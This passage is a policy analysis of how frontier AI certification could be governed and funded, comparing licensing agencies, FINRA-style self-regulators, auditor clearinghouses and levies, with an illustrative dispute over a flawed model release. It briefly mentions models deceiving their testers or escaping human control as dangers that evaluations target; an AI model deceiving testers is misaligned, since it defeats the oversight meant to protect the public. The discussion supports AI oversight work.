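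Anthropic, which any such agency would regulate, has proposed federal oversight modelled on aviation. In aviation, the burden of proof is on the manufacturer, but the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 seems to put it on the government. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the government could act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk" from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond human control. The risk would have to be of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Many evaluations of frontier models are inconclusive. In those cases, an aviation-style regulator would keep the model off the market, while the draft bill would let the developer release it.

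The US government has already blocked AI models without a certification law. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) recounts that after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. The White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions ended after informal negotiations. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the White House tests models in a "black box" and that its approach could become as prescriptive as licensing. Even people who want strict licensing should share the concern about the "black box", because outsiders cannot tell whether officials lifted the restrictions for technical or political reasons.

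CAISI, now named the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, may also be losing its independence from the White House. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. This doesn't show that anyone changed a test result, but a developer that failed a test could try to get the White House to reverse the decision. A statute could require the agency's technical staff to publish their recommendation, without dangerous details, alongside the final decision, so the public could see when a political appointee had overruled them.

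### When the government should run the tests itself

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine existing audit schemes, including those for civil aircraft, radio devices, company accounts, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Government bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were severe or uncertain, where checks were difficult and involved sensitive information, and where a few companies dominated the market. Private auditors did more where regulators needed many fairly standard checks, as with radio devices.

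Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a three-step procedure for legislatures:

1. Decide how critical the audit is, based on the risk, the difficulty of checking the company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. For a critical audit, the company should not choose the auditor.
2. Ask who has the necessary staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently, given the number of audits.
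3. Choose the kind of auditor that fits both answers.

Under this procedure, government staff or government-appointed experts would run the most sensitive tests of Halden 2, including tests that examine the model's internal workings and serious attempts to get its help with weapons. Private auditors under public oversight could check how Halden's board handles safety reports, review most of the company's security, and run standard benchmarks through the interface that customers use. Stein and colleagues estimate that the public body would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU.

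The study describes how governments divide the work and assumes that the division tends to suit each industry. It did not measure which schemes work best. Some of its measures are crude, such as the number of news search results as a sign of public concern. It counts aviation as a field with heavy public involvement, although Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. Still, frontier AI has few companies, uncertain risks and very sensitive information, so it meets all three main conditions for public testing.

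### An industry body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the self-regulatory organization (SRO) for US brokerage firms, and the SEC supervises it. It has more than 3,000 member firms, and a brokerage must join before it can trade securities. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, and can fine, suspend or expel them. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, stresses FINRA's speed. Minor rule changes take effect immediately, and the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Major changes often take a few months.

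In June 2026 Google proposed a similar body for frontier AI. The next month Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a plan for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026), developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Submission would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of release in the US. Google would be a member of this body and would help write rules that bind its rivals.

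Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop another plan, for a FINRA-style regulator that would report to the SEC. The White House was reviewing it in July, but the voluntary accord of September created no such regulator. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise".

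Thomas, a recent Harvard Law School graduate who has been an executive at technology start-ups, has worked out the most detailed version. In April he proposed giving each member company a seat on the SRO's board and creating a new agency to supervise it. By July he had changed both features because he worried that company seats would let one firm push for rules that mainly hurt its rivals, and that a new agency could take years to set up.

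In the July version, every developer with a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must join. Members elect the industry governors. The board has two or three more independent governors than industry governors. A nominating committee with an independent majority proposes new independent governors, who need majority support from each group. Board members serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board can remove them.

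The supervisor would be a new body within the Commerce Department, built from CAISI's testing staff. It could veto people chosen for the board and would approve the SRO's budget and rules. It could also order the SRO to propose a rule by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the response was inadequate. Thomas expects this threat to keep the SRO from writing one set of rules and then stopping.

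Developers could not deploy a model, even inside the company, until it passed the SRO's safety tests. Separate SRO staff would audit developers' practices. Each developer would also appoint safety officers, who might need an SRO licence to sign off a test. Their sign-off, like the lead auditor's signature in Illinois, would make a named person answerable for a false result.

Thomas wants independent governors whom industry respects, but the rule for choosing them gives industry a veto over its own overseers. On a board with eight independent and five industry governors, any three industry governors could reject every candidate who seemed too strict. The statute could instead let the independent governors fill a seat alone after the industry governors had rejected two qualified candidates.

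Thomas would fund the SRO through a charge on companies that supply computing power, with a minimum and a maximum set by statute. No single developer could then threaten the budget by leaving. But some of the largest suppliers have interests in frontier AI. Google trains its own models, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. The statutory minimum is therefore the more important protection.

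### A PCAOB for AI

Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would leave examining developers to the auditors. It would write auditing standards, accredit auditors and check their work, sometimes by having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. It could withdraw accreditation, fine auditors or refer serious cases to others. The government would give final approval to its standards, but the body could pay its staff more than government salaries.

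People from outside both the AI and auditing industries would hold a significant share of the board's seats. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that several governments could appoint and remove board members, so that no single government could capture the body. This would protect it from any one president who opposed it, but Congress is unlikely to let foreign governments choose people who can punish US companies. The governments could more easily agree on common standards and enforce them separately.

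Under a tiered accreditation system, an auditor would first show basic competence in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Specialist endorsements could then cover fields such as biosecurity, cybersecurity or testing whether a developer can control its own models. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work under an accredited auditor. This would let academics and students gain experience, and would help ease the shortage of auditors.

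Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and limit how much of an audit firm's income can come from one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. An audit firm whose only clients were six developers paying equal fees would get nearly 17% of its income from each. It would need other clients or a higher limit, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge.

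Brundage and colleagues consider the risk that a developer sues an auditor over an honest but damaging report. Audit firms have far less money than developers, so even a weak lawsuit could make them refuse to audit the most dangerous models. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice, as long as the protection doesn't leave both auditor and developer free of liability.

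The design by Miles Brundage and his co-authors does not settle who should pay. They want research into alternatives to having developers pay, with progress by the end of 2026. Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, now leads AVERI, a nonprofit institute that promotes frontier AI auditing (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). AVERI would gain influence if governments adopted the plan.

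### Bodies that choose the auditor

In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit and oversee private auditors and assign them to audits. Industry fees would pay for the audits and help new auditors enter the market. The Federation, a think tank that campaigns for more technical expertise in government, also published the plan for CAISI+.

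Having a clearinghouse assign auditors lowers *q* in the honesty condition, as random assignment did in Gujarat. However, Garcia and Siegel Singh make the fee structure opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay out. A mandatory scheme would have to require every covered developer to pay and accept the assigned auditor. The clearinghouse should also choose among qualified auditors by lot, because an official who picked them could send a lenient one to a favoured company.

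Kalkar and colleagues divide the clearinghouse's work in two. A designation body decides which auditors are qualified and reviews their work. A fund administrator collects money from developers, then selects and pays the auditors. The administrator is part of the designation body but is governed separately, and neither developers nor auditors take part in its governance. This separation is useful because an organisation that had chosen an auditor might be reluctant to find that auditor incompetent.

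Auditors would bid for each job with a plan of the tests they would run. An allocation committee, whose members serve fixed terms, would reject technically weak or insecure plans before comparing prices. The developer could object to an auditor because of a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't choose a replacement. The administrator would pay the auditor as it completed agreed stages of work, regardless of its findings. Competitive bidding can match an auditor to a model better than a lottery, but it gives the committee more discretion. It also achieves little if only one qualified auditor applies.

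Part of the fund would go into a protected reserve for repeat tests and emergencies, and neither developers nor the original auditor could block its use. An arbitration authority would settle disputes over access to information, and a panel of other designated auditors would review contested findings. So many new bodies would be excessive for six frontier developers, but Kalkar and colleagues want the scheme to cover companies that use AI as well, which would give these bodies more to do. A smaller scheme could keep the separate fund and the reserve but use ordinary arbitrators.

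### Certifying countries

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave companies and models to national regulators. It would check whether each country's oversight met international standards. Other countries could then ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and stop selling those countries specialised chips. The proposal is partly modelled on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which audits how well governments oversee aviation safety.

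This arrangement would let a country accept foreign certificates without retesting every model, and the international body would not need to see developers' secrets. According to Thomas, Google also favours a long-term system in which each country tests its own companies' models and recognises other countries' approvals. Its weak point is enforcement against powerful countries. If the US or China failed a review, few governments would want to give up its AI products, and the international body might hesitate to publish the result.

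Trager also co-wrote the papers by Stein and colleagues and by Brundage and colleagues, so the three proposals are not fully independent of one another. Owen Larter, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal with 11 others, worked at Microsoft at the time.

### Presidential control and private power

For most of the past century, Congress could protect the heads of some US agencies from dismissal without good cause. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, without claiming good cause. Thomas writes that after the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will. A fixed term would therefore do little to protect the head of a federal AI authority who refused to certify a politically important model.

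Garcia and Siegel Singh add that *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision, also limits agencies, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If Congress required models to be "safe" without defining the word, a court could replace the authority's interpretation with its own. Garcia and Siegel Singh conclude that private auditors should make the technical judgements while a federal body oversees them.

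Moving power to a private body creates a different legal problem. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress cannot let private parties exercise government power unless a public authority supervises them and has the final say. The Cato Institute points to *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, in which a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage through a fast-track process before the SEC had reviewed the merits. The ruling was preliminary and did not affect most of FINRA's powers.

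The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that regulates US racing under the FTC, had a similar problem. In 2022 an appeals court found its powers unconstitutional because the FTC could not freely change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks, but appeals courts then disagreed about whether the authority could enforce the rules.

Thomas's design takes account of these cases. His supervisor can change the SRO's rules, enforce them directly and hear appeals, and a developer can challenge the outcome of an appeal in federal court. Thomas argues that the SRO would still be more independent than an agency, because its board is private and the president could not dismiss the board's members. Limits on the supervisor's power to rewrite rules, such as a duty to give reasons and invite public comment, would further protect the SRO's independence.

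There are two strong counterarguments. First, the more power the supervisor needs to satisfy the courts, the more the president can influence the SRO through the supervisor. The PCAOB's recent budget cuts show how much a supervisor can do without changing any rules. Second, a court could decide that board members with so much public power are effectively government officers, whom public officials must be able to appoint and remove. The 2010 ruling on the PCAOB showed that private status does not guarantee a body's members protection from dismissal.

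Courts would probably uphold an SRO that drafts rules, runs tests and recommends decisions if an agency had real control over the outcome. An SRO that could keep a model off the market on its own authority would be at serious risk of being struck down. Congress could reduce that risk by having the agency issue every refusal, after a review limited to a few days. The SRO would keep some independence in its technical work, but the president would still have considerable influence over the final decision.

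### Exclusion, industry money and drifting boards

The Cato Institute accepts that frontier AI poses real risks but objects to giving one private organisation the power to exclude companies from the market. If a certificate were compulsory, a refusal could cost a developer billions of dollars. Cato also expects an AI version of FINRA to lose the speed that makes it attractive. In 1975, after several failures of self-regulation, Congress gave the SEC much more control over securities SROs, and each new layer of review added procedure.

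Thomas replies that rules are a weak barrier to entry in an industry where a single model costs billions to train, and that the supervisor would decide who must join. This is a good answer to concerns about compliance costs but a less convincing one about delay, because a developer whose rival releases first could lose far more in a month than it spends on tests in a year.

Cato would instead set up several specialist private bodies, each under an agency that knows the field. One for cybersecurity might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biology to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set minimum tests for all of them. The private bodies could test models and grant provisional certificates, but a federal agency would have to make any decision to impose penalties or block a release, or promptly review that decision before it took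 effect.

This division would be easier to defend in court. However, Halden 2 can help with both cyberattacks and biology, so it would need approval from at least two bodies. A danger that no existing agency covers, such as a model deceiving its testers, could also be missed. CAISI would have to test for such dangers itself, which would make it more than the coordinator Cato proposes.

Nguyen and colleagues, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, are more worried about industry's influence. They compare industry funding to issuers paying credit rating agencies. They also doubt that an independent majority is enough, because of "composition drift", in which a board's public members gradually acquire conflicts of interest. For example, a former professor might join the board as an independent governor and later advise an investment fund that owns shares in a developer.

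Thomas's rules address part of this problem. FINRA's public governors may have no material business relationship with an industry member, and an AI statute could apply a similar test every year instead of only at appointment. It could also bar governors from working for a developer until two years after they leave office. Neither rule would stop governors from slowly adopting the outlook of the companies they deal with. Reserving some seats for people nominated by consumer or civil rights groups might help. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

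Nguyen and colleagues would go further and keep industry money away from the people who define what "safe" means. Developers could pay for shared testing tools, while public-interest institutions carried out the evaluations. Any agreement would commit the developer to several years of both funding and access to models, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. Neutral money is hard to find. Tax funding depends on Congress, and some foundations that fund AI safety have donors who have invested in developers. A levy fixed in advance by law may be nearly neutral, since no company could reduce it in response to a strict rule.

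Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer. Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, the US standards institute, and now directs an AI programme at the Brookings Institution. They want a neutral convener and a small coalition of research and civil society groups to help draft the plan, a role that could suit think tanks like theirs.

### A serious flaw a week before release

Suppose Halden plans to release a new model, Halden 3, next Monday. Today its auditor, Tessel, gets the model to write working code that could shut down a hospital's network. Halden replies that Tessel switched off a filter that customers cannot remove, and that the released model would be safe.

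| Design | Who decides on release? | Who can delay it? | Who sees the finding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government licensing agency | The agency | The agency | Halden, Tessel and the agency |
| FINRA-style SRO | SRO staff, then its board, the supervisor and a court on appeal | The SRO or its supervisor | SRO staff, and whoever hears an appeal |
| Specialist bodies under agencies | A federal agency, if anyone wants to block the release | The agency | The specialist body and the agency |
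| PCAOB for AI | Halden, unless another law requires a clean audit | Nobody, without such a law | Halden's directors and executives, and sometimes a regulator |
| Auditor clearinghouse | Halden, unless another law requires a clean audit | Nobody, without such a law | Halden and Tessel, and anyone else the law names |
| Designation body and separate fund | A regulator | The regulator | Halden and the designation body, and the regulator if the model needs a fix |
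| International certifier of countries | The national regulator | The national regulator | The national regulator |

Under the first two designs, Halden needs approval, so the model stays off the market while the dispute continues. Under a PCAOB for AI or a clearinghouse, Halden could release the model on Monday, before the dispute is settled. These two designs make Tessel more likely to report the flaw honestly, but they would need a separate licensing rule to keep Halden 3 off the market. Hassabis's plan would also allow the release at first, because submission would start as voluntary. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government would have to show that the flaw could cause a catastrophe of the required size, and harm to one hospital's network might not be enough.

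The procedures also handle Halden's objection differently. Brundage and colleagues would let Halden correct factual errors, record its response next to the finding, and send any remaining dispute to arbitration without delaying the audit. Kalkar and colleagues would let Halden either fix the flaw and have Tessel retest the model, or ask for a panel of other auditors. A public statement would give the overall result and its limits, and any unresolved dispute would stay in the assessment record. Thomas would start with talks aimed at a repair and reserve formal hearings for rare cases. Any of these procedures could take more than a week.

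Some governors hearing an appeal to an SRO's board might come from Halden's competitors, which would profit from a delay and could learn how the new model works. Thomas sees rivalry as an advantage, because members will want the SRO to enforce rules against one another, but only the independent governors should hear an appeal over a particular model.

A short automatic delay is usually the better choice. Suppose two more weeks would cost Halden $30 million, and releasing the model with a real flaw would cause $600 million in harm on average. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance that Tessel is right exceeds 5%. A longer delay needs stronger evidence. If the dispute lasted 20 weeks at the same weekly cost, Halden would lose $300 million, and that chance would have to exceed 50%.

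Most of this dispute could end much sooner. A second auditor could run Tessel's attack on the stored copy of Halden 3 with the filter switched on, and would probably have an answer within days. If the attack failed, the authority could approve the release on condition that the filter stayed on. If it worked, Halden would have to repair the model before release. A disagreement about how much harm the code could do would take longer, because repeating the test can't settle it.

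A statute could require Tessel to send a serious finding to the authority the same day it reports the finding to Halden. The statute could also stop the release for up to 14 days while a second auditor repeats the test. The authority would then have to rule on the release and publish its reasons. If it missed the deadline, Halden could offer the model to a limited group of monitored customers, so neither side would gain much by stalling. Until Halden had repaired the flaw, the public notice should say only that a serious cyber finding was under review, because the details would help attackers.

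## Estimating the cost and setting the fees

No government has yet drawn up a budget for an authority that certifies frontier models, so any estimate has to start from what comparable bodies spend.

### What testing and oversight cost now

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, had a budget of £66 million in 2025/26, according to its parent department (DSIT, 2025). DSIT reports that the institute employs more than 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 models. The budget is at most £660,000 per technical employee, and it also has to pay for all other staff. It may not include the cost of the public computing to which the institute has priority access.

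The US equivalent, CAISI, is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its budget at $11 million, with $28 million requested for fiscal year 2027. The PCAOB's 2026 budget comes to about $440,000 per planned employee. Fathom's *Congressional Briefing* cites Miles Brundage's estimate that the PCAOB probably employs more people than the whole field of AI assurance.

AI specialists cost more than accountants. Thomas uses $1 million a year as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's salary and doubts that Congress would let civil servants earn that much.

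Few evaluators publish their prices. METR's study of research at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, which would cost roughly $310,000 if each person cost $600,000 a year. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used $400,000 in tokens. If one thorough investigation needs that much labor and that many tokens, it would cost about $710,000, and $5 million would pay for seven. This estimate is rough because the labor and token figures come from different projects.

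### Reviews that a regulator orders and a company pays for

UK financial regulation offers better evidence on the price of compulsory outside reviews. If the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) is worried about a firm's conduct, it can order a report from an outside expert, called a "skilled person". The FCA decides what the expert will examine, and the firm pays. The FCA's *Skilled person reports 2025/26* puts the cost of the 19 reviews completed that year at £47.6 million, an average of £2.5 million each.

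Costs varied widely around that average. According to the FCA's *Information on cost of S166s in the insurance sector in 2025/26* (2026), three of those reviews, all of insurance businesses, cost £624,784 in total, or about £208,000 each. The other 16 therefore averaged about £2.9 million. An AI authority that charged every developer the same audit fee would overcharge some and undercharge others by a large margin.

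Either the firm proposes an expert for the FCA's approval and signs the contract itself, or the FCA hires the expert directly, where appropriate after a competitive tender. The FCA ordered 31 reviews in 2025/26 and hired the expert directly in only five. The FCA's *Skilled person reviews* records eight more reviews in the next quarter, and the FCA did not hire the expert directly in any of them.

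Needing the FCA's approval should discourage firms from proposing an obviously lenient expert, and an expert who wants more of this work has to keep the FCA's trust. But firms still made the first choice in most cases, so an expert also has a reason to be known among firms as easy to work with. An AI authority that copied this power should hire the experts itself.

The power would be most useful after an incident, because the authority could order an investigation without first finding the money. But a regulator that spends a company's money has little reason to economise. Kalkar and colleagues propose that someone independent approve the scope and budget of each extra review, which would also make it harder for the authority to use expensive reviews as an informal punishment.

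### An illustrative budget

Suppose an authority has 150 staff at a full cost of $600,000 each and commissions 24 certification audits a year at $5 million each. The staff cost $90 million and the audits $120 million. A 15% reserve adds $31.5 million, which brings the first year's bill to $241.5 million.

These numbers are illustrative, and the table shows how much the bill changes under other assumptions. The lower estimate uses the PCAOB's average cost per employee and the average price of a skilled-person review, converted from pounds at $1.30. The higher estimate assumes half the staff are engineers costing $1 million each and each audit covers ten questions instead of seven.

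| | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 150 staff | $66 million | $90 million | $120 million |
| 24 audits | $78 million | $120 million | $168 million |
| 15% reserve | $21.6 million | $31.5 million | $43.2 million |
| First-year total | $165.6 million | $241.5 million | $331.2 million |
| Each of six equal shares | $27.6 million | $40.25 million | $55.2 million |
| Share of a developer with 40% of revenue | $66.2 million | $96.6 million | $132.5 million |

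The lower estimate is probably too low because an authority, unlike the PCAOB, would compete with AI companies for staff. In all three cases, the bill falls once the reserve is full, to $210 million in the middle case.

Even the middle estimate is more than eight times the $28 million requested for CAISI, but it is small compared with what developers spend on AI. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that leading companies contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, so six companies would provide $60 million to $300 million a year.

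### Ways to raise the money

| Method | Who gains leverage | How steady the income is | What a small developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | Legislators, and officials who control spending | Can change every year | Nothing directly |
| Fee per application | Developers that submit the most models | Rises and falls with applications | The same as a large one, unless it gets a discount |
| Levy by revenue | The largest developer | Steady, if the law fixes the total and divides it | A share in proportion to its revenue |
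| Charge on computing | The largest suppliers of computing power | Follows spending on AI | A share in proportion to the computing it buys |
| Pooled fund | Developers, if they may stop contributing; otherwise whoever governs the fund | Depends on whether payment is compulsory | Depends on the formula |
| Trust | The founder, when the money runs low | Steady until the trust has spent its money | Nothing, if the founder pays for everything |

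Suppose the six developers earn a combined $100 billion a year, divided 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3%. If they split the $241.5 million equally, the smallest would pay 1.3% of its revenue and the largest 0.1%. A levy proportional to revenue would charge each developer 0.24% of its revenue, which is $7.2 million for the smallest and $96.6 million for the largest.

If the authority instead recovered all its costs through application fees, it would have to charge about $10.1 million for each of the 24 expected models. If developers submitted only 18, it would collect $181.1 million. It would save $30 million on audits but still need $211.5 million, leaving it about $30 million short. Its income would cover that year's staff and audits but leave almost nothing for the reserve. An authority in that position might hesitate to upset a developer that planned to submit four more models. Developers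 could also save about $10 million by describing a new model as a minor update.

A mixed system avoids most of this by paying for the staff and the reserve through a levy and charging a $5 million application fee for each audit. If six fewer applications arrived than expected, fee income and audit costs would both fall by $30 million. The smallest developer would pay a levy of $3.6 million, plus $5 million for each model. Kalkar and colleagues would also set fees in bands according to the expected work, so that developers paid less for a modest change to a certified model than for a new one. They borrow the idea of a sliding scale from the International Accord, under which clothing brands jointly pay for a programme to make textile factories safer.

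### Taxes and charges on computing power

Under a tax-funded system, no developer can threaten the authority's income. But the public pays for checks on products that earn private companies billions, and politicians can change the budget every year. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, received $1.18 billion for fiscal year 2026, excluding projects that members of Congress requested. Gates and Szakal show that the White House then proposed cutting that amount by 28% for 2027, while the House's version of the budget cut it by 13%. The White House wanted more money for CAISI itself, but another administration could reverse that.

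Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorise its funding. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate bill. A larger budget is also not enough. In November, CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

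The UK has planned further ahead. DSIT has allotted the AI Security Institute £60 million a year until 2029/30, which makes it easier to offer specialists long contracts. But this is 9% less than in 2025/26, before adjusting for inflation, and the department can still move money away from programmes that underperform.

Suppliers of computing power would pass Thomas's proposed charge on to all their customers. Developers of foreign and open-weight models would then contribute whenever someone ran their models on US computers. Customers with no connection to frontier AI, such as a university laboratory that rents chips to study proteins, would also contribute, but very little. If US spending on computing power were $400 billion a year, a charge of 0.06% would raise $240 million, and a laboratory with a $1 million computing bill would pay $600.

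The law would have to count computing power that a company supplies to itself, or developers with their own data centres would escape the charge. The authority's income would also fall whenever investment fell. Thomas's statutory minimum and maximum wouldn't prevent this, because both would be percentages of spending on computing power. If that spending halved, the minimum would halve too, but the authority would still have to supervise every model already in use. A minimum set in dollars would protect its income better.

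A pooled fund determines who spends the money, and it can be combined with any of these charges. In Koivula and Tlaie's plan, the fund would select and pay the assessors, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could provide the initial funding. The plan would not legally require developers to contribute, so a developer that disliked one year's reports could stop paying the next year. For this reason, Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory.

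### Meta's Oversight Board

A company can also put money in a trust and give up control of it. Meta did this in 2019 for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. The Board received $130 million at first and a promise of another $150 million later. Under the Oversight Board Trust's *Deed of Amendment* (2023), the trustees may use the money only for the trust's purposes and Meta can't take it back, so the Board could still pay its staff after ruling against Meta.

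The deed doesn't protect future funding. Apart from narrow exceptions, nobody has to contribute more, and the trustees need Meta's consent to amend the terms. In 2024 Meta committed at least $30 million a year for three years (Tolomia, 2026, *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*). Its next contribution, in May 2026, was $13 million (heise online, *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars*).

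In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the Board's co-chair, Carozza, welcomed the money as enough to secure operations through 2028. But Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board*, citing unnamed sources, reports that Meta cut the Board's funding significantly in 2026, signalled more cuts for 2027 and 2028, and told members that it might then stop paying altogether. It also reports that staff expected more layoffs.

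There is no evidence that Meta cut the board's funding to punish a particular ruling, and Platformer mentions a wider effort to reduce costs. But a board that has to ask its founder for more money every few years has a reason to avoid offending it, whatever the founder intends.

A trust large enough to fund the work from its investment income would not have this problem. It would need $5.25 billion to provide $210 million a year at a 4% return, or $875 million from each of six developers. That is a lot to ask for at once, and the trust would still be too small if the number of models doubled. A trust would suit a smaller, steadier task, such as writing standards. At the same return, $250 million would provide $10 million a year indefinitely.

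### The Health Effects Institute

Since 1980, the Health Effects Institute (HEI) has studied how air pollution harms people, with money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry. Carmakers have an interest in the results because regulators can use them to justify stricter emission limits. HEI describes its funding from the two as typically balanced. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, and both work independently of the sponsors and of each other.

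The balance has recently shifted towards industry. HEI reports that in the year to June 2025, EPA grants for its main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. Industry's share of the combined total rose from 55% to 70%, although industry hadn't tried to buy more influence. The timing of grants may explain part of the fall in EPA funding.

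EPA contracts for energy research more than doubled over the same period, to $5.1 million, so HEI's total income rose slightly. But contract money pays for specified work and can't easily replace a general grant. HEI spent $2.5 million more than it received that year.

Joint funding gives government and industry a reason to watch each other, and it would suit research into test methods, which helps developers as well as the public. An AI authority that depended on it could become more reliant on industry whenever the government cut spending. A rule that industry must match each public dollar would make cuts more damaging, because a $10 million cut by Congress would cost the authority $20 million. A safer design would raise the industry levy automatically when public money fell, and keep both funders out of decisions about tests and certificates.

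### Rules that reduce a payer's leverage

Advance payment is the simplest protection. If Halden has paid its levy in January and its audit fee with its application, it can't withhold either when the auditors find a flaw in June. Kalkar and colleagues would write into law advance payment, a power to collect unpaid bills, and rules for refunds and unused money. The refund rules should stop a developer from getting its fee back by withdrawing an application just before a refusal.

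A multi-year budget prevents yearly bargaining, but it achieves little if developers help write the next one, as drug companies do with the FDA's fees. A permanent levy could instead be adjusted each year for inflation and workload using a published formula.

Reserves protect an authority against a bad year. The $31.5 million in the example would cover less than eight weeks of spending. The FDA has to hold at least ten weeks' worth, which here would be about $40 million. If the example authority had filled its reserve but still depended entirely on application fees, receiving 18 applications instead of 24 would leave it $22.5 million short, which the reserve could cover for one year but not two.

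A cap limits the share of income that can come from one company, but someone else has to pay the difference. Under a 25% cap, the largest developer would pay $60.4 million of the $241.5 million instead of $96.6 million, leaving $36.2 million to be covered. Dividing that among the four smallest developers in proportion to revenue would raise the smallest one's bill from $7.2 million to about $10.4 million. Taxpayers could cover the $36.2 million instead, which is a better use of public money than paying the whole bill.

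The people who write the tests need funding separate from application fees, because otherwise a standard strict enough to discourage applications would reduce their own budget. Kalkar and colleagues would divide the fund into five accounts: ordinary audits; repeat tests and emergencies; shared methods and new auditors; public reporting; and administration. They would also separate decisions on grants for new methods from decisions on which auditors get contracts. This would stop an authority from quietly using its research budget to pay for an expensive audit.

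### Whether protected funding weakens accountability

Rules that stop a president from defunding a strict authority would also protect an incompetent one. An authority with protected funding may become slow, wasteful or too bureaucratic, because developers can't take their business elsewhere and a legislature that has given up control of the budget has lost its easiest way to demand improvement.

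This is a good reason to let outsiders examine and limit the spending. Kalkar and colleagues propose that a publicly accountable body approve the fund's budget and fees, and that an independent auditor publish an annual audit of its accounts. Thomas's maximum would prevent the budget from growing without limit. None of these measures would give a developer control over an individual decision.

There should also be a limit on how far the approving body can cut the budget, as the PCAOB's recent cuts show. A cap of 10% a year on cuts would be too weak, because five such cuts would remove 41% of the budget. The minimum budget should instead depend on the authority's workload, such as the number of developers and certified models it has to supervise. The approving body could still cut waste above that minimum if it published its reasons.

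Legislators would keep other ways to respond to poor performance. They could require the authority to publish its waiting times, its costs per audit and the flaws it missed, and they could replace its leaders through a public procedure. They could also change the funding law, but they would have to do so openly. Budget cuts are a poor remedy for slow or careless certification, because an authority with fewer staff will usually work more slowly and less carefully.
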